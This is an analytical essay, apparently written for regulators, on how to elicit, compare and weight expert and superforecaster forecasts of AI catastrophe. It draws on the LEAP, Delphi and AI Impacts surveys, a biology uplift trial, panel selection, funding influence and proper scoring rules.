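LEAP also asked about a smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. The Delphi study uses the same financial threshold but calls such an event catastrophic, while LEAP calls it a "major harm event".

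This question allows a rough check on whether the two panels really disagree. LEAP's experts and superforecasters both gave a one-in-four chance that the smaller event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives about 16% by 2031 for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters, compared with the Delphi panel's 21.5% over a similar period. The Delphi experts still look somewhat more worried, since their threshold of a million deaths is much harder to meet than LEAP's 50. But most of the apparent disagreement disappears when both questions use a $100 billion threshold.

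The superforecasters gave the smaller event a higher probability (70%) than the experts did, so they evidently do not think AI is harmless. If they still give much lower figures than the experts for the death of a tenth of humanity, the 2022 dispute must have been about how an AI accident or attack could grow to that size.

A regulator can avoid much of this confusion by asking about deaths and financial losses in separate questions. She may also want to ask about loss of control, because an AI system, or a small group using one, could take power permanently without killing 10% of the population. Someone who thought this very likely could still give a low probability in answer to LEAP's question.

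### Cause

If 800 million people died, the deaths would be easy to confirm, but it could be much harder to establish that AI was responsible. Suppose a terrorist group uses a chatbot to plan the release of a pathogen, or a government goes to war because an AI system misread a radar signal. Panellists who agree on the probability of these events might still disagree about whether to count them as AI catastrophes.

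The institute's summary of Wave 9 describes the event both as a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and, more broadly, as an "AI-related" one. Panellists' written reasons show that they differed on which catastrophes to count. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought the main non-AI dangers were substantial risks in their own right.

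Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 15% from any cause and 10% from AI. The institute also calculated each person's ratio of AI risk to total risk. The median ratio among experts was about two-thirds under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. Part of that difference could come from labelling, since more wars and pandemics would involve AI if capable systems were widespread.

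The Delphi study divides causes much more finely, but its categories may overlap. It has one category for "dangerous capabilities" and another for "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm", which has a mean of 21.0%. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon plausibly belongs in both. Adding the two figures would therefore count some disasters twice.

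The same caution applies to the study's headline finding, that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − 0.9^18 ≈ 85%.

The researchers did not ask the experts for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring it, because the outcomes are probably correlated. A regulator who needs that probability should ask panellists for it directly, and then ask how it divides among causes.

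A more precise question would specify the role AI must play. For example, it could cover only disasters that would not have happened without AI, with a separate question for those in which an AI system acted against the wishes of the people running it. The two categories call for different policies, such as controls on who can use a model in the first case and tests of the model's behavior in the second.

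### Horizon

Forecasts with different end dates are easier to compare as annual rates. If the danger is constant, at a rate r per year, the probability p that the event happens within T years is 1 − e^(−rT), and so

r = −ln(1 − p) / T

For the Delphi study's 21.5% over five years, this is −ln(0.785) / 5, or about 4.8% a year. Dividing 21.5% by five gives 4.3%, which is close enough for most purposes. The shortcut fails for large probabilities. For the LEAP experts' 62% by 2050, it gives 2.5% a year, but the correct figure is 3.9%.

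The table applies the formula to both panels. For LEAP, the number of years runs from mid-2026 to the end of the year named in the question.

| Event | Group | Probability | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die, slow progress | LEAP experts, median | 0.08% by 2030 | 0.018% |
| | | 1% by 2050 | 0.041% |
| | | 2% by 2100 | 0.027% |
| More than 10% of people die, rapid progress | LEAP experts, median | 1% by 2030 | 0.22% |
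| | | 5% by 2050 | 0.21% |
| | | 10% by 2100 | 0.14% |
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | LEAP experts, median | 62% by 2050 | 3.9% |
| | LEAP superforecasters, median | 70% by 2050 | 4.9% |
| A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or equivalent | Delphi experts, mean | 21.5% over five years | 4.8% |

In the rapid scenario, 1% by 2030 implies a higher annual risk than 10% by 2100. The experts' medians imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and about half that afterwards. A regulator who knew only the figure for 2100 and spread it evenly over the century would underestimate the risk in the next few years by about a third in the rapid scenario and overestimate it by about half in the slow one. Since the rate is evidently not constant, a panel should give forecasts for several dates, including one within the period that the regulator's decision covers.

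The Delphi rate is about 22 times the rapid scenario's rate to 2030, but the two are compatible, mainly because the events differ in severity. LEAP's own smaller harm event shows the effect of severity, with rates of 3.9% and 4.9%. Saeri and colleagues also report means, whereas the LEAP figures are medians, and a few very high estimates can pull a mean far above the median. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, for instance, the median answer to a question about extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes. Saeri and colleagues add that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

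A longer horizon can make a disagreement look smaller. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes the follow-up to the 2022 tournament, reports that worried experts put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptical forecasters put it at 0.12%. For a wider set of harms over a thousand years, the two groups gave 40% and 30%. The organisers had changed the severity of the outcome as well as the date, so readers cannot tell from these figures how much each change narrowed the gap.

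### The assumed scenario

Both panels' headline forecasts are conditional probabilities, which apply only if something else is true. People often quote them without the condition.

In the Delphi study, the experts' mean estimate was 21.5% under "business as usual", in which governments and organisations continue existing practices but add no new measures against AI risks. The mean fell to 12% when the experts assumed that governments and organisations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The researchers did not specify these efforts because they worried that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would influence the answers. They accept that experts may therefore have imagined different policies. One expert might have imagined voluntary testing and another a licensing system, so the drop of nearly 10 points does not show what any particular law would achieve.

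LEAP's scenarios concern technology instead of policy. The institute summarises the result as a roughly fivefold increase in risk if progress is rapid rather than slow. This is right for 2050, when the median rises from 1% to 5%, and for 2100, when it rises from 2% to 10%. For 2030, the median rises about twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. Regulators are most likely to be making decisions for the years covered by this larger multiple, but it is sensitive to small changes in the lower median, and 0.1% instead of 0.08% would have made it tenfold.

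The multiple may reflect more than the effect of speeding AI up, because panellists may have assumed other differences between the two worlds. Rapid progress might be more likely if companies are racing each other or governments have decided not to regulate, and those conditions could be dangerous in themselves. The institute says only that its scenarios "partially identify" the extra risk from rapid progress. In their written reasons, though, both optimists and pessimists described a direct effect of faster progress, that it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before anything killed 10% of humanity.

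To get a single overall probability, a regulator would have to weight each scenario by its own chance of happening:

P(catastrophe) = P(slow) × P(catastrophe if slow) + P(moderate) × P(catastrophe if moderate) + P(rapid) × P(catastrophe if rapid)

The moderate scenario comes from LEAP's first wave, in which panellists chose between three descriptions of the world in 2030. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate one. The Wave 9 summary gives no catastrophe figure for moderate progress. If that figure lies between those for slow and rapid progress, the overall probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is between 3.8% and 7.8%. The 2022 medians for the same event, without any scenario, were 2.13% for superforecasters and 12% for AI experts.

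Unfortunately, the weights of 23% and 28% are not probabilities at all.

### Who decides that it happened

An outcome such as "rapid progress" has no official measure, and people who lived through the same years might disagree about whether it had occurred. LEAP's organisers therefore had the panel decide. They did the same for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do most of what humans can. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines the event as more than half of LEAP's panellists agreeing that AGI exists.

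The organisers asked panellists what percentage of the panel, at the end of 2030, would choose each of the three scenarios as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario, which the report presented as the average expert's probability of that scenario.

Predicting what share of people will vote for an outcome is different from estimating the probability of that outcome. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* gives the example of two panellists who expect 30% of the panel to choose a scenario. One is 51% sure of this and the other is 99% sure, but both would write 30%. Similarly, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote might put the candidate's chance of winning at 90%.

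The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through the problem with numbers. The following is a simplified version. Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it mistakenly if it does not. On average, she should expect the share of votes for "rapid" to be

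0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

The organisers scored forecasts by squared error, which makes 36% the best answer. If they had used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more likely world. The same belief could therefore appear in the results as 36% or 20%, and neither is the 23% a regulator would want to know.

Few panellists probably did this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what the organisers wanted. One superforecaster on the panel later said that he had misread it. The institute has corrected the report, and *Introducing LEAP* now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. But if some people answered with a probability and others with a share of votes, nobody can now tell which answers are which,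 so the correction could not fully fix the data.

Karger and his colleagues asked the question this way so that they could score it in 2030 by counting the panel's votes. Karger also argued that predicting the group's view helps to separate it from the view of a stubborn individual. In his example, a panellist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens would give a useless verdict, but might still predict his colleagues' verdicts well. Karger added that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, and titotal agrees that an error in one question out of 18 does not invalidate the rest.

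titotal's suggestion is to ask for the probability of each scenario directly, and then ask how the panel will vote. The organisers could score the second answer, while readers could use the first. For a regulator this seems well worth the extra minute of each panellist's time.

Panellists may also disagree about what the scenarios describe. A commenter on titotal's post thought even the slow scenario was very ambitious, because it includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, and put the chance of that much progress by 2030 at well under 1 in 1,000. Others thought the slow scenario had already come true. A regulator who uses such forecasts should check how much of each scenario has already happened before deciding which figures apply.

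Even an event with an official record needs exact rules for what counts. In Wave 9, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued a directive suspending foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count under the panel's rules because the models had already been released, though many people would call it a restriction.

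### How much the wording matters

The best evidence on wording comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. Randomly chosen groups received different versions of some questions, so differences between the groups' answers should come from the wording rather than the people.

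The effects on forecasts of AI progress were very large. Researchers asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked the same about every occupation gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is more or less a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The researchers asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, which may have brought practical obstacles to mind. Only those asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

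The answers also depended on whether people received a date and gave a probability or received a probability and gave a date. For the question about tasks, answers from the group given dates implied a 50% chance in 34 years, while answers from the group given probabilities implied a 50% chance in 17 years.

Grace's team used three wordings to ask about extinction. In the first, they asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the second, they gave the cause instead as humans' inability to control future AI systems. The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first.

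The medians were 5%, 10% and 5%. This is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Each person saw only one version of the question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Perhaps mentioning a loss of control made extinction seem more plausible by giving people a specific story to imagine.

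However, the doubling of the median exaggerates the effect of mentioning control. About 47% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10% when asked the general question, and 51% did when the question mentioned control. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so this small shift moved the median from 5% to 10%. When a panel's median falls on a round number, a regulator should ask for the full distribution before reading much into a change.

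With the 100-year limit, the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell to 41%, but the median stayed at 5%. Either most researchers thought that if AI caused extinction, it would do so within 100 years, or they paid little attention to the limit. In the second case, converting their answers to an annual rate would produce a meaningless number.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods argues that the medians are similar enough across wordings to show that researchers' concern about very bad outcomes is real. That seems fair, but the similarity is less useful to someone who needs to know whether the risk is 5% or 10%, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates. It also warns that the term "disempowerment" makes the result hard to interpret. Some researchers mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their comments, so quoting the median as a "5% chance of extinction"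 may overstate what they believed.

AI Impacts has kept its questions almost identical across surveys, which lets it measure changes over time. The median probability of extremely bad outcomes was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts still described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon" when the 2023 paper appeared in a journal in October 2025.

Other organisers have reused the extinction question with changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard University event where the audience answered a version that included the word "unimpeded" in brackets and offered ranges instead of a blank space. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the AI researchers in 2023. The wording may explain only a little of the difference, since the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk and more than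 two years had passed. Nobody can tell how much, because the organisers changed the question, the answer format and the population together. A regulator who wants to compare her panel with an earlier one should copy at least one question word for word and keep its answer format.

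## Choosing panellists by expertise or by track record

A regulator could choose whom to ask about AI catastrophe by how accurately they have forecast AI so far, and enough short-run forecasts have now resolved to try this. Superforecasters did worse than domain experts at predicting what AI systems would be able to do, but better than virologists at predicting how beginners would fare in a laboratory. In both cases, the more accurate people's views on catastrophic risk did not differ much from those of the less accurate.

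### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions on bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI had known answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. That difference could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score matched the tournament's 3rd percentile.

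The groups tied overall but differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to four results that AI systems later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
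| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If forecasters are unbiased, scores should fall in the upper half of the range they expect about as often as in the lower half, and figures like these should average around 50% over many questions. Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would improve, the superforecasters by more.

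On average, the experts had given these four results 2.5 times the superforecasters' probability. All four depended on the same general advance in language models, so together they probably favour the experts' view of AI progress by a ratio much closer to 2.5 to 1 than to 65 to 1, which is roughly what multiplying the four ratios would give if the results were independent.

The experts' advantage on AI also looks less like insight given their results on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did in both fields,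 which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate.

Individual panellists of both kinds failed to outperform two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions favoured the formulas because they asked about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to lift a typical forecaster to around the 84th percentile. The medians may have outperformed the no-change formula, but they did not outperform the trend formula.

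Later forecasts have also mostly underestimated AI progress. In LEAP's first survey, in mid-2025, the median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by 2030. Todd (2026) points out in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. In a late-2025 survey, covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched that figure almost as soon as the survey closed, though a commenter on the piece noted that the score came from only 15 problems, of which the model had solved five.

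Todd, who sits on the panel, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. His comparison is informal, and he had already argued publicly that progress would be fast. If he is right, though, company leaders have the best record on AI capabilities, and theirs are the figures a regulator most wants to check independently.

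Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts either. Todd cites AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

A group that was clearly not neutral about AI did better than the tournament's participants. The newsletter AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through its own readers and social media, to forecast 2025. Three-quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction, above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened. They expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly right about a machine-learning research benchmark,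 but 20 points too low on a cybersecurity one. This does not show that worried people forecast better, because they had to look only one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to look almost three. Within the group, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

### What short-run accuracy says about long-run risk

The Forecasting Research Institute checked whether the tournament's more accurate participants gave higher or lower estimates of catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

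On the tournament's data, neither group's forecasting scores justify dismissing its probability of an AI catastrophe. This undercuts two arguments that a regulator is likely to hear. The first is that the superforecasters' 2.13% should replace the experts' 12% because superforecasters are better forecasters. The second is that the experts' 12% should be preferred because they were less wrong about AI benchmarks.

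It does not follow that the two numbers are equally likely to be right, or that forecasting skill is useless for long-run questions. The test was too weak to show that. Each participant answered only a random selection of the short-run questions, so luck had a large effect on individual scores, and luck in the scores hides any real relationship. If R is the share of the variation in accuracy scores that reflects lasting skill, then

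observed correlation = true correlation × √R

If R is a quarter, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and risk estimates would show up as 0.15. With 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation is also about 0.15, so the institute could easily have missed a relationship of that size. The participants were also all fairly good forecasters, and a narrow range of skill makes any effect of skill harder to detect.

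A more basic difficulty is that someone who correctly predicts that an AI system will win a mathematics medal can still be wrong about whether such a system will kill anyone. A better record on AI progress therefore bears on only part of the dispute, and the survey after the tournament gives a rough idea of how much. Even when superforecasters supposed that cheap AI had fully replaced human labour by 2070, their median probability of extinction rose only to 1%, half of what the AI experts gave without that assumption.

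More results will come in 2030. One tournament question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer will again test views about AI progress but will barely test views about danger.

### Forecasts of a laboratory trial

Forecasts of how AI affects people are closer to what a regulator needs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of summer 2025, with safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with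 AI completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the study by Hong's team before they were known. The table gives the median forecasts of the share of participants who would complete the core tasks, along with the figures Hong's team assumed when deciding how many people to recruit.

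| | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial's planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may help more than subject knowledge in predicting such trials, but they draw no firm conclusion from one noisy result. With only 17 virologists, the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

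The last column makes the ranking less clear. The virologists' large mistake was about how well beginners would do in a laboratory, with or without AI. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. A ratio of two medians is a crude measure, but a regulator judging an AI model mainly wants to know how much the model adds, and on that the virologists were, if anything, more accurate.

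The trial is less conclusive than the gap between 27% and 5.2% suggests. The forecasters clearly expected too many people to finish, about 21 of the 77 with AI, when only four did. But so few people finished in either group that the estimate of AI's effect is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the doubling that many forecasters expected. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps, and Hong and colleagues estimated a 1.4-fold improvement across all the tasks combined, though the range still included no improvement. They advise against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

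Parry's team then looked at whether the results changed the forecasters' estimates of risk. They had asked for the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, deliberately or by accident, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3%, and the middle half ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

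The 15 people who had predicted the trial best, ten of them superforecasters, lowered their estimate from 0.18% to 0.10%. They were a little less worried than the rest, but the difference is tiny compared with the spread among forecasters, where the middle half of estimates spanned a factor of 200. Here too, people's accuracy on the measurable question had little relation to their estimates on the larger one.

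The forecasters also estimated the risk for different possible results of a repeat of the trial with newer models. The median chance of an outbreak was 0.3% if 5% of beginners with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These three points lie almost on a straight line, which would reach about 0.2% if no beginner succeeded. Most of the risk the panel saw in 2028 therefore seems to have had little to do with beginners using AI, perhaps because the definition included laboratory accidents.

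The range of outbreak estimates narrowed considerably in the second survey. Parry and colleagues treat this as a sign that the evidence led the forecasters to agree, but the forecasters had also seen one another's answers, and some may simply have moved their estimates closer to the group's.

### Why the errors point in opposite directions

Forecasters underestimated how well AI could do on tests and overestimated how many beginners would succeed with its help. Separating a model's ability from a person's ability to use it makes both mistakes easier to understand.

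A benchmark score depends on the model alone. Developers can measure it constantly and train towards it, and scores have followed fairly steady trends. Forecasters who expected the next step to be harder than the last were repeatedly wrong. Todd says he set his early-2025 forecasts halfway between the faster recent trend and the slower old one, and that the faster trend held.

Laboratory work also depends on the person doing it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners answering biology questions on a computer were right about 5% of the time without AI and over 17% of the time with it. Little of that advantage carried over to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not tell when an answer was wrong and did not know what to ask next. Two-fifths of participants with AI never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube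 as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because some manual skills are easier to learn by copying than by reading.

Optimism about each step also leads forecasters to overestimate how many people will complete a long procedure. On one of the three core tasks, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, but a participant had to succeed at all three. If each of three independent steps has a 40% chance of success, only 6% of people will complete the sequence. A forecaster who imagines each step going reasonably well can easily arrive at 27%.

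Forecasters sometimes underestimate things other than benchmarks too. The AI Digest forecasters expected three leading AI companies to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' risk in biological, chemical and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. Epoch AI notes that superforecasters and biology experts in another study had also greatly underestimated how much AI could help. OpenAI's rating and the trial's result can both be right, because the rating is a company's judgement of its own models, whereas the trial measured what people managed to do.

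Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe requires judging both how capable AI will become and how much harm someone could do with that capability. If a panel underestimates one and overestimates the other, its final number may be about right by luck, and readers will not be able to tell this from its members' past scores on either part.

### Good forecasters with high estimates

Forecasters with strong track records do not always give low estimates of AI risk. In October 2024, members of Samotsvety, the forecasting group whose takeover estimate came up in criticism of the tournament, estimated the chance that, within ten years, AI would directly cause more than a million deaths in a single year. Their six answers were 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The group combined them with a geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes the sixth root, and got about 10%,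 compared with an ordinary average of 17%.

One forecaster's working shows where a high number can come from. He or she put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 40%, the chance of a million deaths from AI in that case at 70%, and the chance without superintelligence at 20%:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40

The 70% included wars fought with AI, so it overlaps with the group's separate figure for war. Even so, the forecasts are hard to reconcile with the idea that good forecasters see little danger. The highest is 40 times the lowest, a wider gap than that between the medians of superforecasters and AI experts in 2022. A regulator who hired two of these six forecasters at random could get a panel average anywhere from 1.5% to 37.5%.

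A regulator cannot assume that adding superforecasters will lower a panel's estimate. In LEAP's April–May 2026 survey, panellists revised their forecasts from nine months earlier of how important AI would be by 2040. On a ten-level scale, superforecasters raised their forecasts by 0.39 of a level and experts by 0.20. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster now expects AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, compared with 2030 for the median expert. When LEAP asked about a smaller AI disaster by 2050, superforecasters put the probability at 70% and experts at 62%.

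The institute hopes to do better by identifying the LEAP forecasters who have been most accurate about AI, then looking at what they believe about other topics. A record in AI forecasting matches the regulator's problem more closely than a record in geopolitics. Most superforecasters earned the title in the intelligence tournaments, which ended in 2015, and the rest on a public forecasting site run by the company Good Judgment.

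Some panellists will have the best track records by luck. If 400 panellists answered ten yes-or-no questions by tossing coins, about four of them would get at least nine right. And because AI has beaten most forecasts, the current leaders will include many people who guess high about AI on every question and would score well only until progress slowed. The original superforecasters earned their reputation by staying accurate in the years after their selection. A regulator should likewise choose any new elite on one set of questions, and trust them only if they also do well on a later and different set. Some of those questions should be about harm and practical use, where guessing high would have led to mistakes in the laboratory trial.

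### Who agrees to join

However carefully a regulator chooses whom to invite onto a panel, the people who accept will differ from those who refuse. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* documents this unusually well. The panel's organisers listed leading computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, and expanded the lists to 4,013 names to find enough participants. Of these people, 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. The share was 11% for policy researchers and 3.5% for people in industry. By contrast, 60 of the 67 invited superforecasters took part, so self-selection is a much smaller worry for that group.

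People with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those the organisers originally meant to reach but 28% of those who replied. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of the first group and 8% of the second. The organisers corrected for both differences by weighting, counting some people's answers for less and others' for more, and found that this made no meaningful difference to the results.

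That is reassuring about the surveys they checked, which dealt with AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption, but it may not hold for catastrophe, where the movement's members are likely to differ more from everyone else. Suppose affiliated panellists averaged 10% and the others 2%. The panel's average would be 4.2% before weighting and 3.1% after. Weighting also assumes that the laboratory staff who answered think like the colleagues who did not. If an employer discourages its staff from taking part, those who answer anyway may be unusual.

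Referrals can also fill a panel with friends and colleagues who have read the same papers and learned from the same teachers. LEAP's participants recommended 172 further people, and the organisers required them to have a certain number of academic citations or to meet the standard for another part of the sample. This check removed only seven of those who enrolled. It keeps out unqualified people but doesn't limit how many come from the same circle, so ten referrals from one laboratory may add very little independent information. A regulator should record who recommended whom and see whether the median changes without the referrals.

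Differences in pay and effort can also distort comparisons between groups. LEAP pays experts about $167 per survey and superforecasters half as much, yet in the first three surveys the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey and the median expert spent 44 minutes. If superforecasters prove more accurate on some questions, the extra time may be part of the reason.

### Who pays for the exercise

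Funding can compromise a panel even if every panellist is independent. LEAP's funders at its launch were Open Philanthropy, which also supports research on AI risk, and a donor named Craig Falls. Nothing suggests that they influenced the forecasts, but a funder can still shape a study by choosing which questions to pay for.

The laboratory trial had a more direct connection to developers. Two of its funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, had seats on the advisory board, which advised on the design and authorised publication. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design. They registered the main outcome before the trial began and the analysis plan during it, before the analysts learned who had used AI. An independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the people who judged the results did not know those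 assignments. These steps make it hard to bias a result, but they give less protection against a funder who would prefer to keep an unwelcome result private. A regulator should therefore fund her panel herself if she can, and commit in advance to publishing its findings, whatever they are, unless publication would create a security risk.

### Recording affiliations and balancing the panel

Each panellist should declare current and recent employers, shares or options in AI companies, research grants and their sources, and any involvement in a movement with a settled view of AI risk. The regulator needs to define these categories before she sees the forecasts, because the definitions can change the result. The 2022 tournament counted people as affiliated if they had attended an effective altruism meetup. LEAP counts anyone whose employer has had funding ties to the movement, and anyone whose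 work focuses on AI safety. The organisers chose this broad definition to find an upper limit, but under it, giving affiliated people less weight also reduces the influence of people who study AI's dangers for a living. Recording panellists' fields of work separately from their allegiances would avoid this.

For a question about whether a new model could help someone cause mass deaths, a panel of forty might include ten superforecasters, ten AI researchers, ten specialists in the relevant danger, and ten people who know how beginners fare, such as laboratory instructors. Nobody has tested this mixture, but it is worth trying because these people are likely to make different mistakes. The superforecasters were slow to expect AI progress, and the virologists expected too much of beginners. Instructors see beginners fail every term, so they may be less prone to the virologists' mistake.

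Mixing backgrounds can help a lot. Suppose the errors of two people from the same background have a correlation of 0.5, and those of two people from different backgrounds 0.2. Forty panellists from one background are then about as informative as two people whose errors are unrelated, while ten from each of four backgrounds are about as informative as three and a half. Within each background, the regulator should draw names at random from a published list and limit how many can come from one employer, since choosing people for their known opinions would in effect decide the panel's answer in advance.

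The person convening the panel should also ask it a dozen questions that will resolve within a year, some about what AI systems can do and some about what people do with them, and compare the answers with a simple trend line. She will then have a track record on AI to use when choosing her next panel, and will know whether her panellists forecast more accurately than the trend line.

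## Eliciting very small probabilities that may never be scored

A regulator needs her chosen panellists to think hard and report their beliefs honestly. Tournaments encourage both by comparing each forecast with what happened. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) describes a geopolitical tournament whose 2,365 forecasters knew that the organisers would score their accuracy and put the top 20 on a leaderboard. Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by 2100 in that way, and the probabilities are so small that people struggle to express them consistently.

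### Why honesty earns the best score

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p, and reports q. Her Brier score will be (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not, so on average she expects

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her report doesn't affect the first term on the right. The second term is a penalty for reporting anything other than her belief, and it is zero only when q = p. Since a lower Brier score is better, she does best by reporting what she believes.

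The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happened. It is never above zero, and higher is better. She expects

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression with respect to q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, so forecasters again get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. If the organisers used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed the probability was p and reported q would have an expected penalty of p + q(1 − 2p). When p is below 50%, that penalty shrinks as q shrinks, so someone who believed 3% would do best to report zero.

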